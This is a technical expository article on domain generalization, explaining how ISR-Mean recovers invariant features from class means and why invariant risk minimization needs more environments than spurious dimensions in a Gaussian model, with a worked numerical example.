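# Invariant-feature subspace recovery from class means and class covariances

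## The learning problem and its Gaussian model

Invariant-feature subspace recovery (ISR) is a pair of algorithms for training classifiers that keep working when the source of the data changes. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) proposed both in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*. Each algorithm takes labelled data from several sources and compares a statistic of one class across them to find the features whose relation to the label varies by source. It then discards those features and fits an ordinary classifier to the rest. ISR-Mean compares class averages, and ISR-Cov compares class covariances, which measure spread. The proofs that both algorithms succeed assume a Gaussian model of data that Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) built in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* to study an earlier method, invariant risk minimization (IRM).

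### Why a change of background breaks a classifier

Domain generalization is the task of learning from a limited number of data sources to predict well on a new source, without using any examples from it in training, even unlabelled ones. Wang and colleagues trace the problem to a 2011 paper by Blanchard, Lee and Scott.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example. Most training photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A neural network can reach a low training error by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels, but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. This can happen even when optimization succeeds, because the landscape does predict the label in the training set. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over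 all the data, so it uses any cue that lowers that average.

Measurements support this account, with some complications. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a classifier on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras at ten sites in the American Southwest. Each camera was fixed, so its photographs had nearly the same background. The classifier mislabelled 19% of new photographs from the training sites and 41% of photographs from nine other sites, although the mix of species was similar. Cropping each photograph to the animal cut the two error rates to 8% and 20%. The error rate at the new sites was still more than twice that at the training sites, so scenery outside the crop cannot fully explain the gap.

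Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, isolated the background's effect by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. Networks trained only on backgrounds labelled 40–50% of images correctly in a nine-class task, where guessing gives 11%. Networks trained on normal photographs were 6 to 22 percentage points less accurate when the background came from a random class than when it came from the right class. For 87.5% of the foreground objects, the researchers found a background that made the classifier predict the background's class.

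Later models, trained on far more data, have the same weakness. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on synthetic pictures containing a misleading cue. Accuracy was 30 to 50 points lower than on ordinary questions. Part of that gap comes from the benchmark's design, because it includes only cues that had already lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) ran a cleaner test, swapping the backgrounds behind the same birds in 23,176 composite images. Moving a bird off its usual type of background lowered accuracy in all 12 comparisons.

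*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) points out that a drop in accuracy on unusual backgrounds does not by itself prove reliance on the background, since the harder images may also contain classes that are hard to tell apart. Paired swaps avoid this problem by holding the bird fixed, but compositing introduces visual artifacts.

The failure is not inevitable. A wildlife-camera model in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) identified species with 89% to 91% accuracy in desert, savanna and woodland, on datasets from outside its training distribution. That result is an exception. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) sums up nearly a decade of work on such models by saying they "learn the cameras as much as the animals".

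General remedies have been disappointing. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on 95 transfer tasks and found that specialized methods improved only marginally on ERM. In one action-recognition test with video and sound, ERM averaged 68.9% on the unseen source and the best specialized method 71.0%, while a network with access to training data from that source reached 92.8%. The gain over ERM was larger in diagnosing motor faults, from 69.9% to 78.2%, but the ranking of methods changed from task to task. These results are a reason to study a setting simple enough that we can prove what a method will find.

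### Environments and two kinds of feature

An environment is one labelled source of training data with its own distribution, such as a country, a camera site or a period of time. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cows in one environment stand on green pasture, and 90% in another. This difference shows that the link between cows and green backgrounds varies, while the shape of a cow does not. Researchers commonly shuffle their data before training, which destroys this information, so methods such as IRM and ISR record which environment each example came from.

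The theory posits latent features that underlie the observed data but are not observed directly. Given the label, invariant features have the same distribution in every environment, while the distribution of spurious features changes between environments. The word "spurious" is slightly unfortunate, because such a feature may predict the label very well within any one environment, and the label may even cause it. For that reason, Rosenfeld and colleagues call these features environmental instead.

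### The model

The mean of a random vector is the vector of its coordinates' averages. Its covariance is a matrix whose diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates and whose other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. A Gaussian distribution N(m, S), the bell curve in several dimensions, is completely determined by its mean m and covariance S.

In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, every example starts with a label y, which is +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise. The latent features then follow Gaussian distributions that depend on the label:

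z_c ~ N(yμ_c, σ_c² I)

z_e ~ N(yμ_e, σ_e² I)

Here z_c holds the d_c invariant features and z_e holds the d_s spurious ones. The matrix I is the identity, so the features within each group have equal variance and are uncorrelated. Given the label, z_c and z_e are independent.

The learner, meaning the training algorithm, never gets z_c or z_e. It gets a mixture of them. In the linear version of the model, which ISR uses, that mixture is

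x = A z_c + B z_e,

where A and B are fixed matrices. Side by side they form the mixing map R = [A, B]. The model requires R to be injective: two different sets of latent features never produce the same x. Wang and colleagues also let x have exactly d_c + d_s coordinates, for simplicity.

Only the spurious mean μ_e and the spurious variance σ_e² may change with the environment. (The subscript e both marks a quantity as environmental and indexes the environment.) The other parameters, η, μ_c, σ_c², A and B, are the same in every environment. For each training example, the learner is given x, y and the environment's index, but none of these parameters.

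Because a linear mixture of Gaussians is again Gaussian, the examples with label y in environment e have the distribution

x ~ N( y(Aμ_c + Bμ_e), σ_c² AAᵀ + σ_e² BBᵀ ),

where ᵀ turns a matrix's rows into columns. The environment enters the mean only through Bμ_e and the covariance only through σ_e² BBᵀ. ISR-Mean works from the first of these terms and ISR-Cov from the second.

Photographs are not linear mixtures of an animal and a landscape. Wang and colleagues concede that real data are too non-linear for ISR to apply directly, so they run it on the internal features of a trained neural network. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports that foreground and background contributions add up in a strongly linear way in the image vectors of vision-language models. This gives some support to the form A z_c + B z_e for network features, but it is not evidence for the Gaussian shape or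 the equal variances.

### The optimal invariant predictor

Suppose for a moment that the learner could see z_c. Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds of the positive label, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of y = +1 and y = −1. For the two Gaussians centred at μ_c and −μ_c, it is

log(η/(1−η)) + (‖z_c + μ_c‖² − ‖z_c − μ_c‖²) / (2σ_c²).

The squared terms cancel and leave something linear in z_c:

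(2μ_c/σ_c²) · z_c + log(η/(1−η)).

The optimal invariant predictor is the best classifier that uses only the invariant features. Its weights are 2μ_c/σ_c², its bias is log(η/(1−η)), and it predicts +1 when the weighted sum of the features plus the bias is positive. Nothing in this formula depends on the environment, so the predictor's accuracy is the same in every environment. Wang and colleagues note that any invertible linear recoding of z_c gives the same predictions once the weights are adjusted to match, so recovering the subspace of invariant features is enough to find the predictor, even without the original coordinates of z_c.

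The classifier that uses only the invariant features is usually not the most accurate one on the training data. Within environment e, including all the latent features in the same calculation adds the term (2μ_e/σ_e²) · z_e. Whenever μ_e is not zero, this term is informative about the label, and a classifier that omits it makes more mistakes in that environment. The loss of accuracy can be large. In a simulation with three invariant and six spurious dimensions, Rosenfeld and colleagues chose parameters under which the invariant features gave 71.9% accuracy, while the spurious ones allowed 99.8% on data like the training data.

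The reason to accept such a loss is that μ_e can take any value in the test environment. If its sign flips, the extra term pushes towards the wrong label, and if the flipped μ_e is large enough, that term outweighs the contribution of z_c. The optimal invariant predictor minimizes the worst-case risk over all environments the model permits. There is much less reason to use it when new environments are expected to resemble the old ones, as Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge, because ERM already does reasonably well in that case.

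### Counting environments

Theorists in this area compare methods by environment complexity, the number of training environments a method needs to find the optimal invariant predictor. They conventionally assume unlimited data in each environment, so the learner has the exact class means and class covariances, and any failure comes from the method or from having too few environments rather than from sampling noise. This assumption leaves out how much data a method needs from each environment, which may be large even if the method needs few environments in principle.

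A spurious feature looks just like an invariant one in a single environment, so the lowest possible environment complexity is two. ISR-Cov needs only two environments when the spurious variances differ between them, while ISR-Mean and IRM need d_s + 1. This difference matters because the number of spurious dimensions, d_s, is likely to be large. For complex data, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect fewer environments than invariant features, and far fewer invariant features than spurious ones.

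The number of environments required depends partly on how the model is set up. The two class means sit at opposite points, yμ_e, so the negative class's mean adds no information beyond the positive class's. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) drops this symmetry and shows that, when the class means vary separately, a multiclass version of ISR-Mean can work with roughly d_s/2 + 1 environments in the two-class case.

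### A running example

A small case makes all of this concrete. Take one invariant feature and two spurious ones (d_c = 1, d_s = 2), with μ_c = 1, σ_c = 1 and η = 1/2. The observed data have three coordinates:

x = (z_c, z_c + z_e1, z_e2).

A is the single column (1, 1, 0), and B has the columns (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). In the positive class z_c averages 1, so the mean of x is 1 in the first coordinate, 1 plus the first spurious mean in the second, and the second spurious mean in the third. In environment 1, this gives (1, 1 + 2, 0) = (1, 3, 0). The negative-class means are the same vectors with the signs reversed.

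| Environment | Spurious mean μ_e | Spurious variance σ_e² | Positive-class mean of x | Log-odds of the most accurate classifier there | Its accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 1 | (1, 3, 0) | 2z_c + 4z_e1 | 98.7% |
| 2 | (0, 2) | 4 | (1, 1, 2) | 2z_c + z_e2 | 92.1% |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 2z_c | 84.1% |

The covariances follow from the same formula. In environments 1 and 3 the positive class has the covariance matrix with rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1). In environment 2 the rows are (1, 1, 0), (1, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 4).

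The optimal invariant predictor has weight 2 and bias 0, so it only checks whether the first coordinate, x_1, is positive. Its accuracy is 84.1% in every environment. The classifier that is best in environment 1 has an accuracy of 98.7% there, but only 60% in environment 2 and 67% in environment 3. In a new environment with spurious mean (−2, 0) and variance 1, its accuracy is 9%.

ERM still uses spurious features when the three environments are pooled, even with unlimited data. Starting from the invariant predictor, adding a small positive weight on z_e1 lowers the average logistic loss (the usual training loss for a linear classifier), because z_e1 correlates with the label in environment 1 and is noise in the other two. The same is true of z_e2, which correlates with the label in environment 2.

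Three more terms from linear algebra describe what a better method has to find. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among the vectors it can produce. Its kernel is the set of vectors it sends to zero. An eigenvector is a non-zero vector that the matrix only rescales, by a factor called its eigenvalue. The eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero are the non-zero vectors in the kernel. In the example, BBᵀ has the rows (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Its rank is 2, the coordinate axes are eigenvectors with eigenvalues 0, 1 and 1, and its kernel consists of the multiples of (1, 0, 0).

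The inner product of x with the kernel direction (1, 0, 0) is x_1 = z_c, which contains no spurious features because (1, 0, 0) is perpendicular to every column of B. The column of A, (1, 1, 0), is the direction in which z_c moves the data, but its inner product with x is 2z_c + z_e1, which a change of environment can corrupt. The learner has to find directions perpendicular to every column of B without observing B.

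## Why invariant risk minimization needs more environments than spurious dimensions

IRM looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment, rather than estimating B. This relies on the optimal classifier for spurious features differing between environments. When there are few environments, a single classifier is still optimal in all of them for some spurious features.

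### The objective

Let Φ be a featurizer, a function that turns the data x into features, and let w be a classifier that acts on those features. Write R^e(w∘Φ) for the average loss of the combination in environment e. Arjovsky and colleagues define IRM as follows:

minimize Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to: w minimizes R^e(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, in every training environment e.

A pair (Φ, w) is feasible if it meets the constraint. The constraint contains a separate optimization problem for each environment, which makes IRM hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. The result is IRMv1:

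minimize Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w R^e(w·Φ)‖² ] over Φ, with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Here Φ outputs the final score and w is a single number. The gradient is zero when no small rescaling of the score would lower the loss in environment e, and λ controls how strongly the objective penalizes nonzero gradients. Fixing w at 1 excludes no linear invariant predictor, because any such predictor can be rewritten as one score with w = 1. As λ grows, the penalty approaches the hard constraint.

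IRMv1 is still non-convex, so the result of training can depend on the initialization. A small penalty is also weak evidence of invariance. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) shows that when the training environments are very similar, the penalty can stay small for a featurizer that relies on spurious features and become large only in the test environments.

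In the Gaussian model, the constraint reduces to one equation per environment. Take equally likely classes and a linear score a·z_c + b·z_e. In the positive class, this score has mean a·μ_c + b·μ_e and variance σ_c²‖a‖² + σ_e²‖b‖². The best rescaling of a Gaussian score is twice its mean divided by its variance, so w = 1 is optimal when

σ_c²‖a‖² + σ_e²‖b‖² = 2(a·μ_c + b·μ_e).

A non-zero linear score is feasible exactly when it satisfies this feasibility equation in every training environment. The running example's optimal invariant predictor, 2z_c, is feasible because it has mean 2 and variance 4 in every environment.

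### How many environments are enough

Each environment adds an equation, so enough of them should leave only invariant solutions. Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee of this kind for regression, where the label is a linear function of the invariant features plus noise. If x has d coordinates and Φ has rank r, the guarantee requires more than d − r + d/r environments in "linear general position", a condition that keeps the environments from being redundant. A predictor that is invariant across those environments is then invariant across all environments. In the running example, d = 3 and r = 1, so the guarantee requires more than five environments.

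They called this result pessimistic, and in their experiments two environments were often enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues object that nothing in the IRM objective determines the rank of Φ, so the guarantee does not describe what IRM's minimizer will do. The guarantee also gives no lower bound on the number of environments needed.

Their own Theorem 5.1 supplies both directions for the Gaussian model. When E > d_s, every feasible linear solution with a non-zero classifier ignores the spurious features, provided the environments meet two non-degeneracy conditions:

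- **Means:** if μ_e = Σ α_i μ_i, where the sum runs over the other environments, then Σ α_i ≠ 1.
- **Variances:** the ratio (σ_e² − Σ α_i σ_i²) / (1 − Σ α_i) differs between at least two environments.

The condition on means keeps any spurious mean from being an affine combination of the others, that is, a combination whose weights sum to one. (More than d_s + 1 points in d_s dimensions always violate this, so with more environments it has to apply to d_s + 1 of them at a time.)

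The condition on variances looks opaque, but the feasibility equation explains it. Suppose a feasible score has b ≠ 0. Rearranging the equation gives

σ_e² = (k + 2b·μ_e) / ‖b‖², where k = 2a·μ_c − σ_c²‖a‖².

Only μ_e on the right-hand side depends on the environment. A feasible score can therefore use spurious features only if the spurious variance is a fixed affine function of the spurious mean. The ratio in the condition on variances would then be the same in every environment, which the condition rules out, so b must be zero.

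The condition on variances always fails with exactly d_s + 1 environments, because an affine function in d_s dimensions can take any values at d_s + 1 affinely independent points. In the same way, some straight line passes through any two points of a graph. The failure does no harm if the variances are equal, because b·μ_e must then be the same in every environment, and since the means affinely span the space, b must be 0.

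With unequal variances, a predictor that uses spurious features can satisfy IRM's constraint. This happens with one spurious dimension and two environments when the spurious means are 1 and 2, the spurious variances are 1 and 4, and μ_c = σ_c = 1. The score 2.374z_c + 0.667z_e then satisfies the feasibility equation in both environments. Its accuracy is 89.1% in the first and 91.3% in the second, compared with 84.1% for the invariant predictor. Its logistic loss is also lower, so IRM selects it over the invariant predictor.

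Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that the optimal invariant predictor is IRM's global minimum if and only if E > d_s, which is slightly too strong. Having E > d_s rules out spurious solutions except in coincidental cases, and the invariant predictor is sometimes still optimal when E ≤ d_s. With all three environments of the running example, a spurious solution would need k = 16/9, but k cannot exceed ‖μ_c‖²/σ_c² = 1, so IRM's optimum is the invariant predictor.

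### A spurious solution that passes the test

The other half of Theorem 5.1 shows that when E ≤ d_s and the spurious means are linearly independent, some feasible solution uses spurious features and has a strictly lower logistic loss and error rate than the optimal invariant predictor. Even a perfect optimizer would therefore return a classifier that depends on the environment.

To build such a solution, Rosenfeld and colleagues look for a unit vector p with

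pᵀμ_e = σ_e² μ̃ in every training environment,

where μ̃ is one number shared by all of them. This is a system of E linear equations in d_s unknowns, and linear independence of the means guarantees a solution. Among the solutions, they take the one with the largest μ̃.

Combining the spurious features gives a single feature, s = pᵀz_e, which has mean yσ_e²μ̃ and variance σ_e² given the label y. The best coefficient on s is twice its mean at y = 1 divided by its variance, so σ_e² cancels and the coefficient is 2μ̃ in every training environment. Since s is independent of z_c given the label, the best weights on z_c stay at 2μ_c/σ_c². The same classifier is therefore optimal in every training environment, and it beats the invariant predictor because s adds information about the label.

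Environments 1 and 2 of the running example have spurious means (2, 0) and (0, 2) and spurious variances 1 and 4. The two equations are

2p_1 = μ̃ and 2p_2 = 4μ̃.

They give p = (μ̃/2, 2μ̃). Setting the length of p to 1 gives μ̃ = 2/√17 ≈ 0.485 and p = (1, 4)/√17. The coefficient on s is 4/√17 ≈ 0.970, so the full score is

2z_c + (4/17)z_e1 + (16/17)z_e2.

| Environment | Mean of s, positive class | Variance of s | Best coefficient on s | Accuracy of this score | Accuracy of 2z_c |
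|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 0.485 | 1 | 0.970 | 86.7% | 84.1% |
| 2 (training) | 1.940 | 4 | 0.970 | 91.8% | 84.1% |
| 3 (new) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 81.6% | 84.1% |
| 2 with its spurious mean reversed (new) | −1.940 | 4 | −0.970 | 51.7% | 84.1% |

The solution satisfies IRM's constraint in the first two rows but would violate it in environment 3, because s is useless there and its best coefficient is zero.

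The size of μ̃ measures how much this solution relies on spurious information. With environment 1 alone, μ̃ is 2 and the construction gives 2z_c + 4z_e1, the most accurate classifier in that environment. Adding environment 2 reduces μ̃ to 0.485. Each new environment adds a constraint on p, so μ̃ can only fall or stay the same, and more environments can reduce the reliance on spurious information even before their number reaches the threshold.

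That protection may be small. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a feasible classifier using only s, and no invariant features, has a lower error rate than the invariant predictor in any environment where σ_e μ̃ > ‖μ_c‖/σ_c, given a mild condition on class balance. In their toy calculations, this inequality held until the number of environments was on the order of d_s − d_c. The running example narrowly fails to satisfy the inequality, with s alone giving 68.6% accuracy in environment 1 and 83.4% in environment 2.

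Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the threshold in the simulation with three invariant and six spurious dimensions, reversing the spurious means at test time. With up to six environments, IRM did about as badly as ERM. With more than six, it did far better and approached the optimal invariant predictor, so the gap at d_s + 1 did not appear. However, training often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they tuned λ and the learning rate carefully. A few runs found the invariant solution with only six environments. They suspect that with six environments the spurious solution is a single point, which an optimizer can easily miss.

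### When the limit applies to every method

Theorem 5.1 applies to IRM and methods like it, and does not rule out another algorithm succeeding with d_s environments or fewer. In the construction above, the probability of the label given z_c and s is the same function in both training environments, so an objective that requires this stronger kind of match also accepts the solution. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to several alternative objectives, including one that penalizes differences in loss between environments. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes another objective and proves that it removes all spurious features from a linear predictor. The proof does not assume Gaussian noise, but it still requires more than d_s environments.

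Every method needs at least d_s + 1 environments in one case, when the spurious variance is the same in all of them. This is because two worlds can then produce the same training data but have different right answers.

Suppose σ_e² = σ² in every environment and E ≤ d_s. The differences between the spurious means span at most E − 1 dimensions, which is fewer than d_s, so some unit vector u is perpendicular to all these differences. Then u·μ_e equals the same number c in every training environment. Given the label y, the feature u·z_e therefore has mean yc and variance σ² in every training environment. It is still spurious, because its mean may change in a future environment.

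In a second world, this feature is invariant, and one informative coordinate of z_c is spurious, though its class means happen to be the same in every training environment. If σ and σ_c differ, we rescale the two features so that each has the variance of its new group, and adjust the columns of the mixing map to compensate. The second world satisfies every assumption of the model. It has the same d_c and d_s, its spurious means are affinely independent if the original ones were, and x, y and the environment index have the same joint distribution. Yet its optimal invariant predictor uses u·z_e and ignores the exchanged coordinate of z_c. An algorithm can't distinguish the two worlds from the data, so it can't return the optimal invariant predictor in both.

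Suppose environments 1 and 2 of the running example both have spurious variance 1. Their means (2, 0) and (0, 2) differ along (1, −1), so u = (1, 1)/√2 and c = √2. The right classifier is 2z_c in the original world, with 84.1% accuracy, and 2(z_e1 + z_e2) in the second world, with 92.1%. If a new environment in the original world has spurious mean (−2, 0), the classifier 2(z_e1 + z_e2) has only 7.9% accuracy there. If a new environment in the second world reverses the mean of z_c, the accuracy of 2z_c drops to 15.9%.

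In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) used a similar exchange to prove that a learner cannot identify invariant features from pooled data without environment labels. In their example, one feature agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments, and another agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. The pooled data would look the same if the second feature agreed 85% of the time in both environments and the first agreed 70% of the time in one and 80% in the other. Environment labels distinguish these two possibilities, but they do not resolve the ambiguity in the Gaussian case above, where the learner already has them.

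Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) give a related result for regression in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, where environments differ only in how the label shifts the spurious features. Differences between E environments have rank at most E − 1, so their general guarantee needs at least d_s + 1 environments. If the shifts are the same in every environment, no amount of data identifies the invariant features. They note that fewer environments can suffice when the spurious variation has a simpler structure. This is compatible with the two-worlds argument, because knowing that structure in advance could rule out the second world.

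The two-worlds argument is also consistent with the lower count of roughly d_s/2 + 1 environments, which Wang and colleagues reached by letting the two class means vary separately. In that case, u must be perpendicular to the differences between environments in both class means. Up to 2(E − 1) of these differences can be independent, so the argument guarantees a suitable u only while 2(E − 1) < d_s.

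### Information that IRM leaves unused

If the spurious variance changes between two environments, the exchange no longer works, because no spurious direction has the same variance in both. In the running example, s has variance 1 in environment 1 and 4 in environment 2, while z_c has variance 1 in both. Data from these two environments are enough to identify the correct solution, which ISR-Cov finds by comparing covariances. IRM still selects the spurious solution, because its constraint requires only that the ratio of mean to variance stay fixed.

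IRM can still fail when the covariance changes in richer ways across environments. In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) let the spurious covariance in each environment be an arbitrary matrix plus random noise. They proved that if E ≤ d_s and the means are linearly independent, IRM still has a feasible solution that uses only spurious features. Each environment again contributes one equation, whose solutions form an ellipsoid through the origin. After a reduction to E dimensions, these ellipsoids meet in an even number of points for almost all covariances. The origin is one of these points, so there must be another, which is a spurious predictor.

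Their own algorithm repeatedly projects the data onto features whose class covariances match across a fresh group of environments. The number of environments it needs grows only logarithmically with d_s. They also describe a simpler method that needs only a constant number, but call it "extremely brittle" because it relies heavily on the data model.

IRM ignores changes in variance because Arjovsky and colleagues wanted to keep features whose own distribution changes, as long as the rule for predicting the label from them does not. In their introductory example, a cause of the label has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in another, but the best prediction from it is the same in both. A method that kept only features with a stable distribution would discard that cause. In the Gaussian model, the invariant features never change in this way, so IRM gains nothing by ignoring changes in variance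 and loses the information they contain.

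## Recovery from class means

ISR-Mean is more direct than IRM. It measures how the mean of one class changes from one environment to another. Only the spurious features change this mean, so a classifier can avoid them by using only the directions in which the mean stays constant.

### The algorithm

The inputs are labelled data from E environments and the number of invariant features, d_c. Wang and colleagues then proceed as follows:

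1. In each environment e, average all the positive-class examples. Call this class mean m_e.
2. Average the class means over the environments to get m̄, and subtract m̄ from each of them.
3. Apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the centred class means.
4. Keep the d_c directions with the lowest variance, which is zero when the data are unlimited, and make them the rows of a matrix P.
5. Replace every example x, from either class, with Px, pool the environments, and fit a linear classifier by ERM.

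PCA describes how a set of points spreads out. It finds the eigenvectors of the points' covariance matrix, here

C = (1/E) Σ_e (m_e − m̄)(m_e − m̄)ᵀ.

The eigenvectors of C are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the E class means, one per environment, along its eigenvector. Because C is computed only from these means, it contains no information about how individual examples scatter around their mean.

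In the running example, the positive-class means are (1, 3, 0), (1, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 0). Their average is (1, 5/3, 2/3), and subtracting it leaves (0, 4/3, −2/3), (0, −2/3, 4/3) and (0, −2/3, −2/3). The matrix C then has rows (0, 0, 0), (0, 8/9, −4/9) and (0, −4/9, 8/9).

| Eigenvector of C | Variance of the class means along it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | keep |
| (0, 1, 1) | 4/9 | discard |
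| (0, 1, −1) | 4/3 | discard |

The kept feature is x_1, which equals z_c. Logistic regression on x_1 gives weight 2 and bias 0, which is the optimal invariant predictor.

Step 1 has to separate the classes. The average of both classes together in environment e is (2η − 1)(Aμ_c + Bμ_e), which is zero in every environment when the classes are equally common, so the movement would disappear. (ISR-Regression, a variant for numerical labels, does average each whole environment.)

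The centring in step 2 is just as important. The three class means in the example lie in the plane x_1 = 1, which does not contain the origin. They are linearly independent, so no direction is perpendicular to all three, and without centring the method would find no direction to keep. Wang and colleagues state in their proof that the uncentred means have rank d_s, which is 2 here, but their rank is 3. This error does not invalidate the proof, because the rest of it uses the centred means.

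### Why it works

Wang and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that, with unlimited data and more than d_s environments, C has exactly d_c zero eigenvalues and the fitted classifier is the optimal invariant predictor. The proof has three parts.

**The kept directions are the kernel of Bᵀ.** The invariant part of the class mean is the same in every environment, so it cancels when we subtract one class mean from another:

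m_e − m_e' = (Aμ_c + Bμ_e) − (Aμ_c + Bμ_e') = B(μ_e − μ_e').

In the same way, each centred class mean equals B(μ_e − μ̄), where μ̄ is the average of the spurious means. The variance of the class means along a unit vector v is therefore

vᵀCv = (1/E) Σ_e [ (Bᵀv) · (μ_e − μ̄) ]².

A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero. The variance along v thus vanishes exactly when Bᵀv is perpendicular to every μ_e − μ̄. If these vectors span all d_s spurious dimensions, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so Bᵀv = 0. The kernel of Bᵀ has dimension d − d_s = d_c, because the mixing map is injective and B therefore has d_s independent columns. This gives d_c zero eigenvalues and d_s positive ones. (The published proof calls C positive-definite, but it can only mean positive-semidefinite. A positive-definite matrix has no zero eigenvalues and would leave no directions to keep.)

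**The kept features contain everything in z_c.** The rows of P are perpendicular to the columns of B, so PB = 0 and

Px = PAz_c + PBz_e = PAz_c.

PA is a d_c × d_c matrix. If PAw = 0 for some vector w, then Aw is perpendicular to the kernel of Bᵀ, so it is a linear combination of the columns of B. Then Aw = Bu for some u, and injectivity forces w = 0. PA is therefore invertible, and Px is z_c in different coordinates.

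With unlimited data, ERM with logistic regression on Px makes the same predictions as the optimal invariant predictor. The joint distribution of Px and y is the same in every environment, so the pooled data have that distribution too. The log-odds of the label are linear in z_c and hence in Px, so logistic regression recovers them. The fitted weights on Px are 2((PA)ᵀ)⁻¹μ_c/σ_c². Wang and colleagues take this last step from a lemma of Rosenfeld and colleagues, which gives the best linear weights for any linear mixture of the latent features.

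ISR-Mean needs no condition on the spurious variances because the first part of the argument doesn't use them. This gives it an advantage over IRM when there are exactly d_s + 1 environments. In the earlier example, which had one spurious feature with means 1 and 2 and variances 1 and 4, IRM's score put weight 0.667 on the spurious feature. ISR-Mean identifies the single column of B as the direction along which the class mean moves, removes that direction and recovers the invariant predictor.

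ISR-Mean is also easier to compute. The averages need no optimization, and standard routines solve the eigenvector problem reliably. The logistic loss of a linear classifier is convex, so the final fit has no poor local optima, whereas IRM's objective does not guarantee this.

### Finding a feature is different from finding where it sits

ISR-Mean returns the directions perpendicular to the columns of B, although a reader might expect the columns of A from the name "invariant-feature subspace". In the running example, it returns (1, 0, 0) rather than (1, 1, 0).

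A classifier that uses the sign of 2z_c + z_e1, the feature that (1, 1, 0) picks out, is right 96.3% of the time in environment 1, where z_e1 helps. In a new environment with spurious mean (−2, 0) and variance 1, the two contributions to the mean cancel and accuracy falls to 50%. The sign of x_1 is right 84.1% of the time in both environments. ISR-Mean avoids (1, 1, 0) because the class means vary along it, with variance 4/9 after scaling the direction to unit length.

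Wang and colleagues state the theorem correctly. They multiply each kept direction by the mixing map, which converts it into weights on the latent features, and show that these weights are nonzero only on z_c. Their geometric description is looser. The class means lie in a shifted copy of the column space of B, and the method needs the directions perpendicular to that space, but they place the means in a "spurious-feature subspace" and take the "tangent subspace" as the invariant one.

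In the 2023 version of the work, Wang and colleagues add the matching claim that the discarded directions, multiplied by the mixing map, put weight only on spurious features. This is true only if every column of A is perpendicular to every column of B. In the running example, the discarded plane contains (0, 1, 0), whose inner product with x is x_2 = z_c + z_e1. The discarded feature x_2 is therefore partly invariant, but discarding it loses no invariant information because x_1 already supplies z_c in full.

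The two subspaces coincide when the mixing map is orthonormal, meaning its columns are perpendicular and have unit length. The synthetic binary benchmarks in both papers use either the identity or a random orthonormal matrix, so they cannot reveal a confusion between the two subspaces.

### The exact condition on the spurious means

The proof used one property of the environments, that the vectors μ_e − μ̄ span all d_s spurious dimensions. Equivalently, the differences μ_e − μ_1 span them, or no single hyperplane contains all the spurious means. Means with this property are called affinely spanning. The means must not all be equal when d_s = 1, all lie on one line when d_s = 2, or all lie in one plane when d_s = 3.

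The guarantee holds if and only if the means affinely span the spurious space. If their differences miss some direction in that space, C has more than d_c zero eigenvalues, and the invariant directions cannot be distinguished from the extra ones using the class means. E means have at most E − 1 linearly independent differences, so the condition requires at least d_s + 1 environments.

The papers instead assume that no spurious mean is an affine combination of the others. This is their Assumption 1, which the 2023 paper calls affine independence, and it is the same condition on means as in the IRM theorem. It always fails with more than d_s + 1 environments. Theorem 1 also requires E > d_s, so read literally, its hypotheses hold only when E = d_s + 1. Rosenfeld and colleagues say that the condition fails only for a set of environments of measure zero, which is true only when E ≤ d_s + 1.

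Extra environments do not harm ISR-Mean. A direction has zero variance when the class means have the same coordinate along it in every environment, so adding an environment can remove such a direction but cannot create one. If the running example gains a fourth environment with spurious mean (−2, 0), the third mean, (0, 0), is halfway between (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which violates Assumption 1. The new class mean is (1, −1, 0), and (1, 0, 0) is still the only direction with zero variance. The theorem still applies because it needs affine spanning rather than Assumption 1. In simulations by Wang and colleagues with d_s = 5, the method keeps working with up to ten environments, although Assumption 1 allows only six.

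Given exact class means, a learner who knows d_c can check the condition by counting the zero eigenvalues of C. If there are more than d_c, the class means have not varied along some spurious direction. Without knowing d_c, the learner can only check whether the rank of C keeps rising as new environments arrive. If it stops rising, the method may have found every spurious direction, or the class means may not yet have varied along the remaining ones.

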